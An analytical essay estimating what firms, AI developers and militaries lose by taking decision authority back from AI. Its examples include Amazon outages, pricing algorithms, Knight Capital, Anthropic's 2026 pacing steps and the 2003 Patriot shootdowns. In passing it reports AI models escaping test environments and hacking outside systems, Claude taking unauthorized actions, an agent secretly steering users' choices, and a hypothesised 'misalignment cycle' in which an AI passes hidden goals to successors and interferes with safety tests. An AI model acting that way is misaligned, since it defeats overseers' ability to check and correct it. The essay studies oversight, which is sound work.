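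Klarna's later results are mixed. *Klarna announces exec departures, lowers outlook* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that its shares plunged in August 2026 after it lowered its forecast. But customers spent $4.5 billion with its card in the third quarter, more than double the amount a year earlier (*Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%*, PYMNTS, 2026). Too much else affects a lender's shares and card sales to attribute either result to the human agents. No published figures isolate what those agents cost or how many customers they kept, and it is unclear whether rival lenders followed. Klarna is also delegating more to AI elsewhere. *From returns to restaurant bookings* (Klarna, 2026) announces an assistant that chooses products and buys them for customers.

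Commonwealth Bank of Australia seems to have overestimated how much work its AI would save. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced calls. The bank put the reduction at 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. That is about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 jobs, fewer than a worker in most call centres would usually handle. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones.

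The union had an interest in winning the dispute, but the bank conceded the main point. It told the magazine HRD that it had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). The bank reversed the job cuts, but the bot may have kept answering calls. These accounts date from the time of the announcement, too early to show what happened to costs and waiting times or whether other banks changed their plans.

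Amazon restored human sign-off on AI-assisted code in March 2026, requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for such changes (The Decoder, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*). The decision followed several outages of its retail website, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours. An internal note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Amazon's cloud division had a separate 13-hour outage the previous December after an AI tool deleted and recreated a coding environment, according to eWeek's *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website*.

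Amazon disputed the diagnosis, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. The company said that only one of the retail incidents directly involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code was not the root cause. If Amazon is right, the new approvals would have prevented few of the outages. The news reports appeared within days of the decision, so they cannot show whether outages became rarer, how much the engineers slowed down, or whether competitors copied the rule.

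A company considering such a rule can still work out how many outages it would have to prevent to pay for itself. Suppose engineers make 10,000 AI-assisted changes a month, and a senior colleague who costs $150 an hour spends 20 minutes reviewing each one. The reviews cost $500,000 a month. If an outage costs $5 million, the reviews break even by preventing one every ten months, not counting the cost of delaying the changes.

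However, Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that reviewers will not catch everything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that even experienced developers assume code is correct because it has passed automated tests. If reviewers catch only one serious fault in four, their reviews are worth the cost only when AI-assisted changes would otherwise cause an outage at least every two and a half months.

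### Which reversals become public

All three companies reversed course after complaints, rising workloads or outages. Delegation may therefore have already failed at these companies, and their experience could understate the penalty of withdrawal for others.

Suppose delegation raises profits by 5% at 80 companies and lowers them by 3% at 20. If only those 20 withdraw, an observer will see profits recover and may conclude that withdrawal pays. If all 100 withdrew, their average loss would be 3.4% of their profits without the AI.

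A company that withdrew authority from its AI and lost customers may also quietly restore it. If that case goes unreported, the penalty again looks smaller than it is. Some successful withdrawals may stay private too, because managers had promised savings from AI and do not want to explain the change. Estimating the typical penalty requires data on a whole market, including companies that have nothing to announce. Economists have such data for pricing. Many firms have handed that task to software, and competitors can see the prices it sets.

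### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at five large American online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers could change a price within an hour, one changed prices daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday mornings. When a weekly retailer changed a price, the two fast retailers changed their prices for the same product more often than usual over the next three days. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

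In Brown and MacKay's model, a slow retailer does not necessarily lose out. It knows that its fast rival will respond to any price it sets, so it gains little from a price cut that the rival will soon undercut. It therefore charges more, which lets the rival charge more too.

Suppose two shops sell a product that costs them nothing. Each sells 100 × (1 − *p* + 0.8*p*′) units a week, where *p* is its own price in dollars and *p*′ is the other's. If both set prices at the same time, each charges $0.83 and earns $69 a week. If instead one shop sets its price weekly and the other responds at once, the fast shop's best response to a price of *p* is 0.5 + 0.4*p*. The slow shop therefore expects to sell 100 × (1.4 − 0.68*p*) units, and earns most by charging $1.03. The fast shop then charges $0.91.

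| | Slow shop earns | Fast shop earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both price at the same moment | $69 | $69 |
| One prices weekly, the other responds at once | $72 | $83 |

A shop that switches from pricing at the same moment as its rival to pricing once a week earns $3 more than before, but it still incurs a competitive penalty because it falls $11 behind the rival. A shop that already prices faster than its rival loses $14 if it slows down to price at the same moment.

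Brown and MacKay fitted a version of this model to the five retailers. They estimate that the differences in speed raise average prices by 5% and total profits by 10%, compared with a market where all five set prices simultaneously. The fast retailers gain the most. These estimates come from a simulation, and the price gaps in the data could partly reflect differences in costs or customers. The model also leaves out software's ability to respond better than people to changes in demand.

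Fast repricing software is cheap. MacKay and Brown, in a letter to the British competition authority, cite a supplier that charges $249 a month for software that responds to competitors in 90 seconds and $79 for hourly repricing. The software's effect on sales and margins therefore matters more to an estimate of the penalty than its price does.

### German petrol stations

The retailers' study compares firms with different technology, while *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) follows the same German petrol stations before and after they adopted pricing software. It uses prices from every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. Software that learns from earlier results became widely available in 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that used it. The economists therefore looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price,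 by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks.

Stations that adopt the software may also have better managers or differ in other ways that affect their profits. The study therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of whether headquarters was promoting it. A decision at headquarters should depend little on conditions at any single station.

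In areas with two stations, average margins did not change if only one adopted. If both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%. The increase began roughly a year after adoption, and stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own. This suggests the software had learned that undercutting was unprofitable. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) reports figures from a later version of the study, with an average increase of about 15% for adopting stations and almost 40% in areas with two or three stations where all of them adopted.

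Suppose these effects would reverse if a station went back to human pricing. If its only rival still sets prices by hand, the average margin would stay the same, so withdrawal would probably cost little. If both use software, the margin would fall by 3.2 cents, or 28% of its new level. But the station would not necessarily fall behind its rival, which would lose about as much because the high margins depend on both stations using software.

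If both stations withdrew, they would be worse off than when both delegate, but drivers would benefit from lower prices. The study observed adoption rather than withdrawal, though, and people who had watched the software match every price cut might go on pricing the same way.

### When every firm automates

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a market where all the firms can end up worse off when they all delegate work to AI. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings, but the worker then spends less on what the industry sells, and the firm shares those lost sales with its competitors.

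Let *s* be a firm's saving from automating one job, ℓ the sales the industry loses as a result, and *N* the number of identical firms. Each firm loses ℓ/*N* in sales for each job it automates, so it automates whenever *s* > ℓ/*N*. The firms gain as a group only if *s* > ℓ.

Suppose a worker costs $100 and an AI costs $50. Workers spend 80% of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs replace a fifth of their wages from other sources. Each automated job saves the firm $50 but reduces the industry's sales by $64, or $12.80 for each of five firms. The table shows the change in one firm's profit per automated job.

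| | Its four rivals keep their workers | Its four rivals automate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its worker | $0 | −$51.20 |
| The firm automates | +$37.20 | −$14.00 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, because automating is worth $37.20 more to a firm whatever its rivals do. If only one firm goes back to human workers, it gives up the $50 saving and recovers just $12.80 in sales. Each of its rivals also recovers $12.80, at no cost. A tax of $51.20 per automated job, equal to the loss that a firm imposes on the other four, would remove the incentive to automate.

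In an extension of the model, AI also produces more than the workers it replaces, which lets firms compete for market share. Suppose five firms make 100 units each and AI raises a firm's output to 150. The first to automate increases its share from 20% to 27%. Once all five have automated, each is back at 20%. If one firm then stops using AI while the others continue, its share drops to 14%. A company can therefore lose market share by giving up AI even if AI has brought it no lasting advantage.

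The dilemma in the table depends on high values for ℓ. Few industries could expect their workers to spend 80% of their pay on the industry's own products. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's own illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and 30% of lost wages are replaced. Lost sales are then half the saving, so some automation benefits all the firms, although in a market with many competitors they automate twice as much as would be best for them as a group. The model is theoretical, and it equates automation with layoffs. If a retail chain returned decisions to staff it still employs, the change would cost less than the model implies and do less to restore demand.

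### The cost of failing to stop at Knight Capital

The pricing studies and the automation model cover ordinary gains and losses but leave out rare failures that can cost a company more than years of relying on human decisions would. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital began sending unintended orders. The software was conventional code rather than AI, but it had authority to trade without a person's approval.

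According to the SEC, the US markets regulator, Knight had left an unused function in the system that sent its orders to the market. The company then installed new code incorrectly, and the code set off the old function. The system could no longer recognise when an order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

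Knight had chances to stop. Compliance Week reports that an internal system sent staff 97 emails about a related error before the market opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted in time. Once trading began, engineers searched for the fault while orders continued to go out. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the firm's risk-monitoring tool could not automatically stop orders when they passed a set limit.

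An exchange can halt trading for everyone, but Knight would have had to stop alone and lose the morning's business to competitors. Its loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At that rate, stopping after ten minutes would have saved roughly $360 million, far more than Knight would likely have earned from the customers it turned away. A group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco, according to Finextra.

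If a company expects a failure of this size once in 20 years, it should add $23 million a year to the cost of delegating. A trial of a few months would probably not include such a failure.

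## Estimating the penalty for a company that builds AI

A company that builds AI increasingly uses AI to do research on its next model. If it takes that work back from AI, the next model may arrive later. That delay would also slow work on the model after it, so a small loss of speed today can become a large one within a few years. By contrast, a retail chain that takes purchasing back from AI may lose sales, but its decision won't affect the quality of next year's purchasing software.

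### A lasting slowdown and a single delay

Suppose two companies each need six months to build their next model. One leaves most research decisions to AI, and each new model shortens the work on the following one by 20%. The other has taken some of those decisions back, and each new model shortens the work by only 10%. This company finishes its second model 0.6 months after its rival, its fourth 2.9 months after and its fifth 4.4 months after.

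If the second company instead stops once for six weeks and then delegates as much as its rival, it reaches every later model six weeks late, so the delay does not compound in this way. The gap in capability can still grow, because six weeks is 23% of the time the faster company spends on its first model but 56% of the time it spends on its fifth.

Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up its own development. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI.

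### What AI companies have handed off

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe how AI companies are transferring their research to AI agents. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems and the software that monitors them. They divide the handoff into doing the research, reviewing the agents' work, and making decisions. The handoff is complete when agents develop their successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation. The companies expect this to happen in 2027 or 2028.

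| Part of the work | Figures from the companies | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Claude writes over 90% of the code Anthropic adopts. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort per human workday. | Direct much of the work and combine the results |
| Review | Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. At OpenAI, 0.001–0.01% of agents' coding sessions go to further review. | Check a small selection of cases |
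| Decisions | Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. | Set the overall direction and approve major steps |

Anthropic says the AI "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the output. Under that definition, the rise to 26% does not support the conclusion Pistillo and colleagues draw from it, that companies are increasingly handing off important decisions such as whether a model is safe to deploy. Anthropic, which had its own models rate the work, also says Claude is not fully autonomous in any part it measured. In the retail example, this is closer to an AI that writes orders for a buyer to approve than to one that orders alone. Pistillo and colleagues themselves describe decision-making as the least advanced part of the handoff, and say people still decide whether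 to start a large training run or release a model.

The figures for execution also need care. Anthropic puts more than 90% of its research and development work at or above a level called "AI collaborates", where agents do large pieces under close human direction. Claude leads 26% of the work, which leaves about two-thirds at the "AI collaborates" level itself. The share of code that an AI writes measures how much it produces, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that the relationship between that share and research progress is uncertain.

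Their review figures are consistent with one another. If the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, 100,000 flags a week imply 50 to 100 million transcripts. Fifty human reviews cover at most 0.0001% of them. But that percentage counts only dedicated safety reviews on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and leaves out engineers who read what their own agents produce.

Human approval can still be weak. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Judging the agent's influence would also require knowing how often people choose that option without the agent. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies test approval more directly by planting flawed proposals among those that need it and counting how many the approvers reject. A company that takes decisions back from AI could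 use the same test to find out whether its staff have regained real authority.

### Does holding back keep getting more expensive?

Pistillo and colleagues argue that, under Amdahl's law, each new step a company hands off to AI brings a larger proportional gain than the one before. The incentive to keep delegating is strongest if an early advantage can become permanent, and Anthropic has written that such an advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

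Anthropic also reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Eliminating every wait would make a session about five times faster. The company would gain less, because an engineer can run several sessions at once and an idle session may not delay anyone's work.

Computing power also limits how fast the penalty rises. Suppose a new model needs 60 days of computing, 60 days of other research, and five days when everything waits for human decisions. Those decisions lengthen the schedule by 4%. If AI reduces the other research to three days, they lengthen it by 8%. They lengthen it by 83% only if the computing also shrinks to three days. Pistillo and colleagues accept that computing power constrains progress. They cite an estimate that if all the world's most brilliant people worked at one AI company with a hundredth of the computing power, there would probably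 be less progress than there is today. So the penalty for having humans make major decisions probably rises, but much more slowly than it would if human attention were the only bottleneck.

Giving up AI's help altogether would slow a company far more than withdrawing the AI's authority, because an AI without authority can still write code and propose experiments while people decide which ones to run. If AI's help accounts for all of the doubling that METR found, a company without it would work at half its rivals' pace and lose a three-month lead in six months.

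A company can also return part of the review to people. At ten minutes each, 417 full-time reviewers could read all 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag in a week. At $300,000 a year per reviewer, this would cost $125 million annually, or about 0.15% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public in November 2026. Reading every transcript, flagged or not, would take between 200,000 and 400,000 people. Both estimates depend on the ten-minute figure, which is optimistic for a long, technical session. Because people would read the transcripts after the agents had acted, the review would not slow the company's research.

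The benefit of withdrawing authority from AI may rise along with the competitive penalty. Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which an AI with goals its developers did not intend trains its successor to share them and interferes with the tests that would reveal them. They report that standard tests failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from one it had deliberately trained to be misaligned. In the break-even rule, handing more research to AI can increase both *c*, the competitive penalty, and *q*, the risk that the company's own AI ruins it, so a rising penalty alone is not a sufficient reason to keep delegating.

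### Anthropic's steps of November 30, 2026

Anthropic has begun an unusually public test of what a leading AI company loses by slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive announced several steps that he called voluntary and unilateral. Johnson (2026) notes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that these steps followed a summer in which several companies' models escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into outside systems.

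Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the main steps:

- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security staff can use it immediately.
- Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the software that detects harmful uses.
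- It has moved dozens of technical staff from teams that make models more capable to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others.

Some headline writers confused the delay in pretraining with the pause in releases. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the delay affects a model that does not exist yet and that current models remain available.

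The 14-day wait comes closest to withdrawing authority, because it keeps the newest model out of capability research. But older versions of Claude can continue that research with whatever authority they already have, and the rule does not require a person to take over any of their decisions. The wait postpones a new delegation and leaves existing ones in place. So does another measure that Johnson reports, under which Anthropic limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing.

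The pretraining delay only slows development. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, and delaying a training run does not narrow the decisions they are allowed to make. The release pause keeps customers from delegating work to a more capable model but does not change how Anthropic uses its own models.

Moving staff could increase or reduce AI's authority. The capability teams will have fewer people to direct their agents, so they may leave more decisions to AI unless they also do less research. The safety teams will be able to check more of the agents' work. If ten of the people who moved each read ten transcripts a day, Anthropic's human reviews would rise from 50 to 550 a week, though that would still be less than 1% of the flagged cases.

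None of the steps clearly returns decisions from AI to people, so their results will be better evidence of the cost of slowing down than of the cost of withdrawing authority.

### Comparing the steps with Anthropic's lead

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial". He writes, in the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. The table takes "a few months" to mean three months, or 13 weeks, and assumes that Anthropic leads by that much and that its rivals do not slow down.

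| Step | Time lost | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a lead of 6–12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, for each model | Up to 2 weeks | 15% | 4–8% |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Up to 6 weeks | 46% | 12–23% |
| Release pause, for each month it lasts | 1 month of sales of the new model | 33% | 8–17% |
| Staff transfer, for each year, if it slows research by 5% | 2.6 weeks | 20% | 5–10% |

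The 5% figure is only an illustration, since Anthropic has not said how much the transfer will slow its research. The release pause has no fixed end. It uses up a commercial lead rather than a research lead, because the company can keep developing models it does not sell.

The 14-day wait should delay the company's research by much less than 14 days. Suppose Anthropic trains three frontier models a year, and they account for the whole doubling in speed that METR found. Each model then makes research about 26% faster than the one before. Using the older model for two weeks would set the company back about three days, or 3% of a three-month lead.

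The six-week delay would probably hurt Anthropic's competitive position substantially, even if it sets the company back by less than six weeks because researchers can improve their methods while they wait and the computers can be used for other work. If Anthropic's lead over its closest American rival is only one month, losing the full six weeks would put it behind. In Gan's model, each month of delay reduces the company's expected payoff by 2.75%, so six weeks would reduce it by about 3.8%.

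An earlier delay suggests that a company can recover from even a serious setback. In the summer of 2022, according to Futurism, Amodei held back a powerful model because of its risks. A few months later OpenAI released ChatGPT and got the attention that Anthropic might have had. Four years later, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record. But this is a single case of a company that survived, and a delay may be harder to make up now that AI does more of the research.

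### How investors and rivals responded

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on the day of the announcement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. ABC News reports that they closed at $106.45, up 15.9%.

That does not show that the delay cost the company nothing. Nolan mentions rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and these may also have affected the price. The shares were also volatile. Parekh notes that they had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before, so they had risen by more than 10% to reach $91.88 before Amodei's essay appeared. Price changes of that size could easily hide a 3.8% loss. Investors may also have cared more about the risk of an accident or of new regulation than about six weeks of research.

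OpenAI responded within hours. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve.

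OpenAI proposes to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

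OpenAI's plan would limit how capable AI becomes, but not directly how much of the research AI controls. Two companies could have models with the same perplexity while one required human approval for every experiment and the other required none. The plan would affect delegation indirectly, because OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI as admitting that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance. OpenAI still intends to build an automated AI researcher.

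OpenAI had also slowed down before Anthropic's announcement. In August it paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training in some environments while it improved its monitoring, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI says it then paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Both companies have acknowledged such costs, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), but neither seems to have published a figure.

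OpenAI's customers did not leave in the weeks after the August pause. By September 11, it had launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so high that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. However, a company can sell models it has already trained while it pauses work on the next ones, so any loss of customers would come months later, when the next model was late.

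These events fall between an unrestrained race and firm cooperation. In September, Fortune (2026) described the two companies as competing to appear more concerned about safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers to a more capable product. Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories that month, but Siddiqui expected agreement to be difficult.

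### Objections to Anthropic's test

Anthropic could abandon the steps as soon as they became expensive. According to Parekh, Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments. The company has weakened its safety policy before. Futurism reports that in February 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended the weaker policy by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

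An experiment is still useful for estimating the penalty. A company risks less by withdrawing authority from AI if it can reverse the decision, so it may learn the penalty even if it would never have accepted a permanent rule. But Anthropic would learn more if it announced in advance which losses would make it stop. Without such a threshold, it could stop because of a real penalty or merely because a rival released an impressive model.

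Critics can also object that 14 days is too short. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the wait his own company is trying. Under the earlier assumption of three models a year, Anthropic loses about nine days of progress a year by waiting 14 days. If it waited 60 to 90 days, it would lose 37 to 56 days a year, a large part of a three-month lead. If all its rivals waited as long, it would lose little or none of that lead.

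The difference between the two periods is therefore what one would expect from a company that fears a competitive penalty, but it does not prove that the fear is justified. A company may also prefer a short wait because it wants the new model's help, whatever its rivals do. And a model that can do harm in its first two weeks of research may still be able to do so in the third week.

Another objection is that Anthropic profits from looking responsible. Gizmodo argued in September that calls for a slowdown let AI companies look like champions of safety without doing much. An analysis by Fudan University (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a public offering only days before it urged laboratories to slow down or pause in June.

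Amodei says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a reputation for good conduct helps Anthropic recruit and puts pressure on its rivals. The gain reduces Anthropic's net penalty, which is the figure that matters for its own decision. But part of the gain may come from being the first or only company to act, in which case a rival that copied the practice later could lose as much and gain less.

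The gain in reputation is also uncertain. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and that shortly before the company's market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. But the steps of November 30 are harder to dismiss as publicity than the June appeal, because moving staff to safety work means giving up other work they could have done.

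Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set an example, it leads others to race as well, and that its standards remain far too low. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, though he thinks the leader has more influence. If they are right, Anthropic would keep some influence over the industry's safety practices after falling behind, so its lead is worth somewhat less than a winner-take-all model implies.

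### Evidence that would reveal a real penalty

The 14-day wait should be the easiest step to measure. During the wait, Anthropic could have its staff do a sample of capability research with the older model, then give similar tasks to the new one afterwards. Multiplying the difference in speed by 14 days would show how much progress the company lost. A loss of three days per model would suggest that it could wait longer without falling far behind, while a loss close to 14 days would suggest that even this wait set it back considerably.

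The pretraining delay is harder to judge. If Anthropic starts in January, its next model should reach a given level of performance up to six weeks late. Evaluators could compare the dates on which Anthropic and its rivals reach the same score on the same tests, before and after the delay. One late model would prove little, because companies' release dates vary by more than six weeks for many other reasons. Falling further behind with each of the next three or four models would be better evidence of a lasting slowdown, perhaps caused by moving staff.

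Customer departures would be more direct evidence of a commercial penalty. Anthropic's quarterly results could show slower revenue growth, but not the reason for it. The company would need to know how many customers moved to a competitor, and whether they left for a model more capable than any it was willing to release. It could offer a discount to a random selection of customers who are considering leaving. If even a large discount kept few of them, capability probably mattered more to them than price.

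Anthropic's own decisions may also indicate whether its managers consider the penalty bearable. They probably do if the company extends the delay because its safety work is incomplete, but probably do not if it shortens the delay soon after a rival's release, exempts more kinds of research or quietly moves staff back.

Rivals' behaviour will affect all these measurements. Suppose Anthropic loses no customers by the summer of 2027. If OpenAI and Google have continued at full speed, that would be good evidence that one company can slow down by several weeks without serious harm. If they have slowed down too, Anthropic may have kept its customers only because they did, and a company that slowed down alone could still lose some.

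## Estimating the penalty for a military

An AI company that slows down can measure its losses in weeks of research, but a military may have to measure them in seconds because the enemy keeps acting while an officer decides. The penalty depends on how long the decision takes compared with the time available, and on what the enemy can do before the officer decides.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

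Missile defence leaves the least time for a decision. A course presentation from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) gives the flight time of an Iraqi Al Samoud missile as three to four minutes. If a battery needs one minute to detect and classify the missile, and its interceptor needs another minute to reach it, a three-minute flight leaves 60 seconds for the decision. The battery can still intercept the missile if an operator at the console takes ten seconds to decide, but not if a distant headquarters takes 90 seconds.

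Officers usually have minutes to review a proposed target. The US military's Maven Smart System, a data platform from Palantir, provided real-time targeting and ranked targets during operations in Iran, according to Capital Brief. Suppose such a system proposes 1,000 targets a day and an officer spends five minutes on each. The reviews would take 83 hours a day, so ten or eleven officers could do them in eight-hour shifts. The main cost would then be staff, provided the targets stay in place long enough to be reviewed.

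Planning a campaign takes days, and a person can review the plan in hours. The table compares the three cases, using illustrative times.

| Decision | Time available | Time a person takes | Effect of human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing at a missile, with approval from a distant headquarters | 60 seconds | 90 seconds | No interception |
| Striking a vehicle that will soon move | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | The strike goes ahead, at the price of more staff |
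| Approving a plan that took three days to write | Days | 2 hours | Less than 3% longer |

Jervis's point about surprise attacks applies to nuclear command. Nuclear command belongs with planning only if a country's weapons can survive a surprise attack. If they can't, its leaders have less than about half an hour to decide, because that is how long an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Governments can change how much time leaders have, as the United States did when it took its bombers off alert in 1991.

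Faster machines can also move a decision from one row of the table to another, because approval takes up a larger share of the total time as the other steps speed up (Amdahl's law). A three-minute approval is a tenth of a 30-minute strike but half of a six-minute one, and the target may drive away during those three minutes.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

For decades, the US Army has given the software in its Patriot air defence system the authority to fire. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley, a psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, warned the Army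 in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode. The Army instead shortened crew training and taught crews to trust the system.

On March 23, 2003, early in the Iraq invasion, a Patriot battery protecting an airfield in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. FlightGlobal reports that British investigators suspected a power failure in the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly, but also blamed the Patriot's classification criteria, its rules for firing and its crew's training. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the Patriot crew lacked information that might have led them to overrule the system, including the fact that a second Tornado with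 working identification equipment was flying alongside. American investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence (DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)).

The next day, another Patriot battery locked its radar on an American F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it.

Commanders then took back some of the system's authority. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On April 2, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic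 mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

The standby order had put a person back into the process without letting him decide whether to fire. He thought he was approving a precaution, but the software treated his approval as permission to shoot.

The second withdrawal went much further. The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved each shot. Commanders also barred crews from fully automatic operation, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. Hawley writes that such approval often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile, so the order in effect removed Patriot from combat.

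The restriction turned out not to weaken the defense, because Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to intercept. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine missiles that threatened defended areas during the war. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. Friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate could lead Patriot to shoot down a friendly plane, and each shot that the restriction prevented was far more likely to be a mistake than in a war with many missiles and few friendly planes.

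The commanders could not be certain that the missiles had stopped. Suppose they had expected the next two weeks to repeat the previous two, with nine more missiles and three more airmen killed by Patriot. If each missile that got through killed ten people, the restriction would have saved lives on balance only if it let through fewer than one missile in 30. A slow approval chain would probably have let through more than that. The coalition also feared chemical warheads, and a single missile carrying one could have killed far more than ten people.

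The small penalty in 2003 is therefore evidence only about fighting an enemy that had run out of missiles. The Defense Science Board recommended more control by operators but accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic system. Hawley agrees that people could not cope with a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive at once. A military can act on both conclusions by keeping the automatic mode but withdrawing its authority wherever friendly aircraft greatly outnumber incoming missiles. It would have to decide in advance who may switch the authority back on, and teach crews what the switch does.

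### Drones that lose contact with their operators

Iraq could not stop American officers from talking to their batteries. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last part of the flight. If the pilot's commands no longer reach the drone, giving the decision back to the pilot means the drone misses its target.

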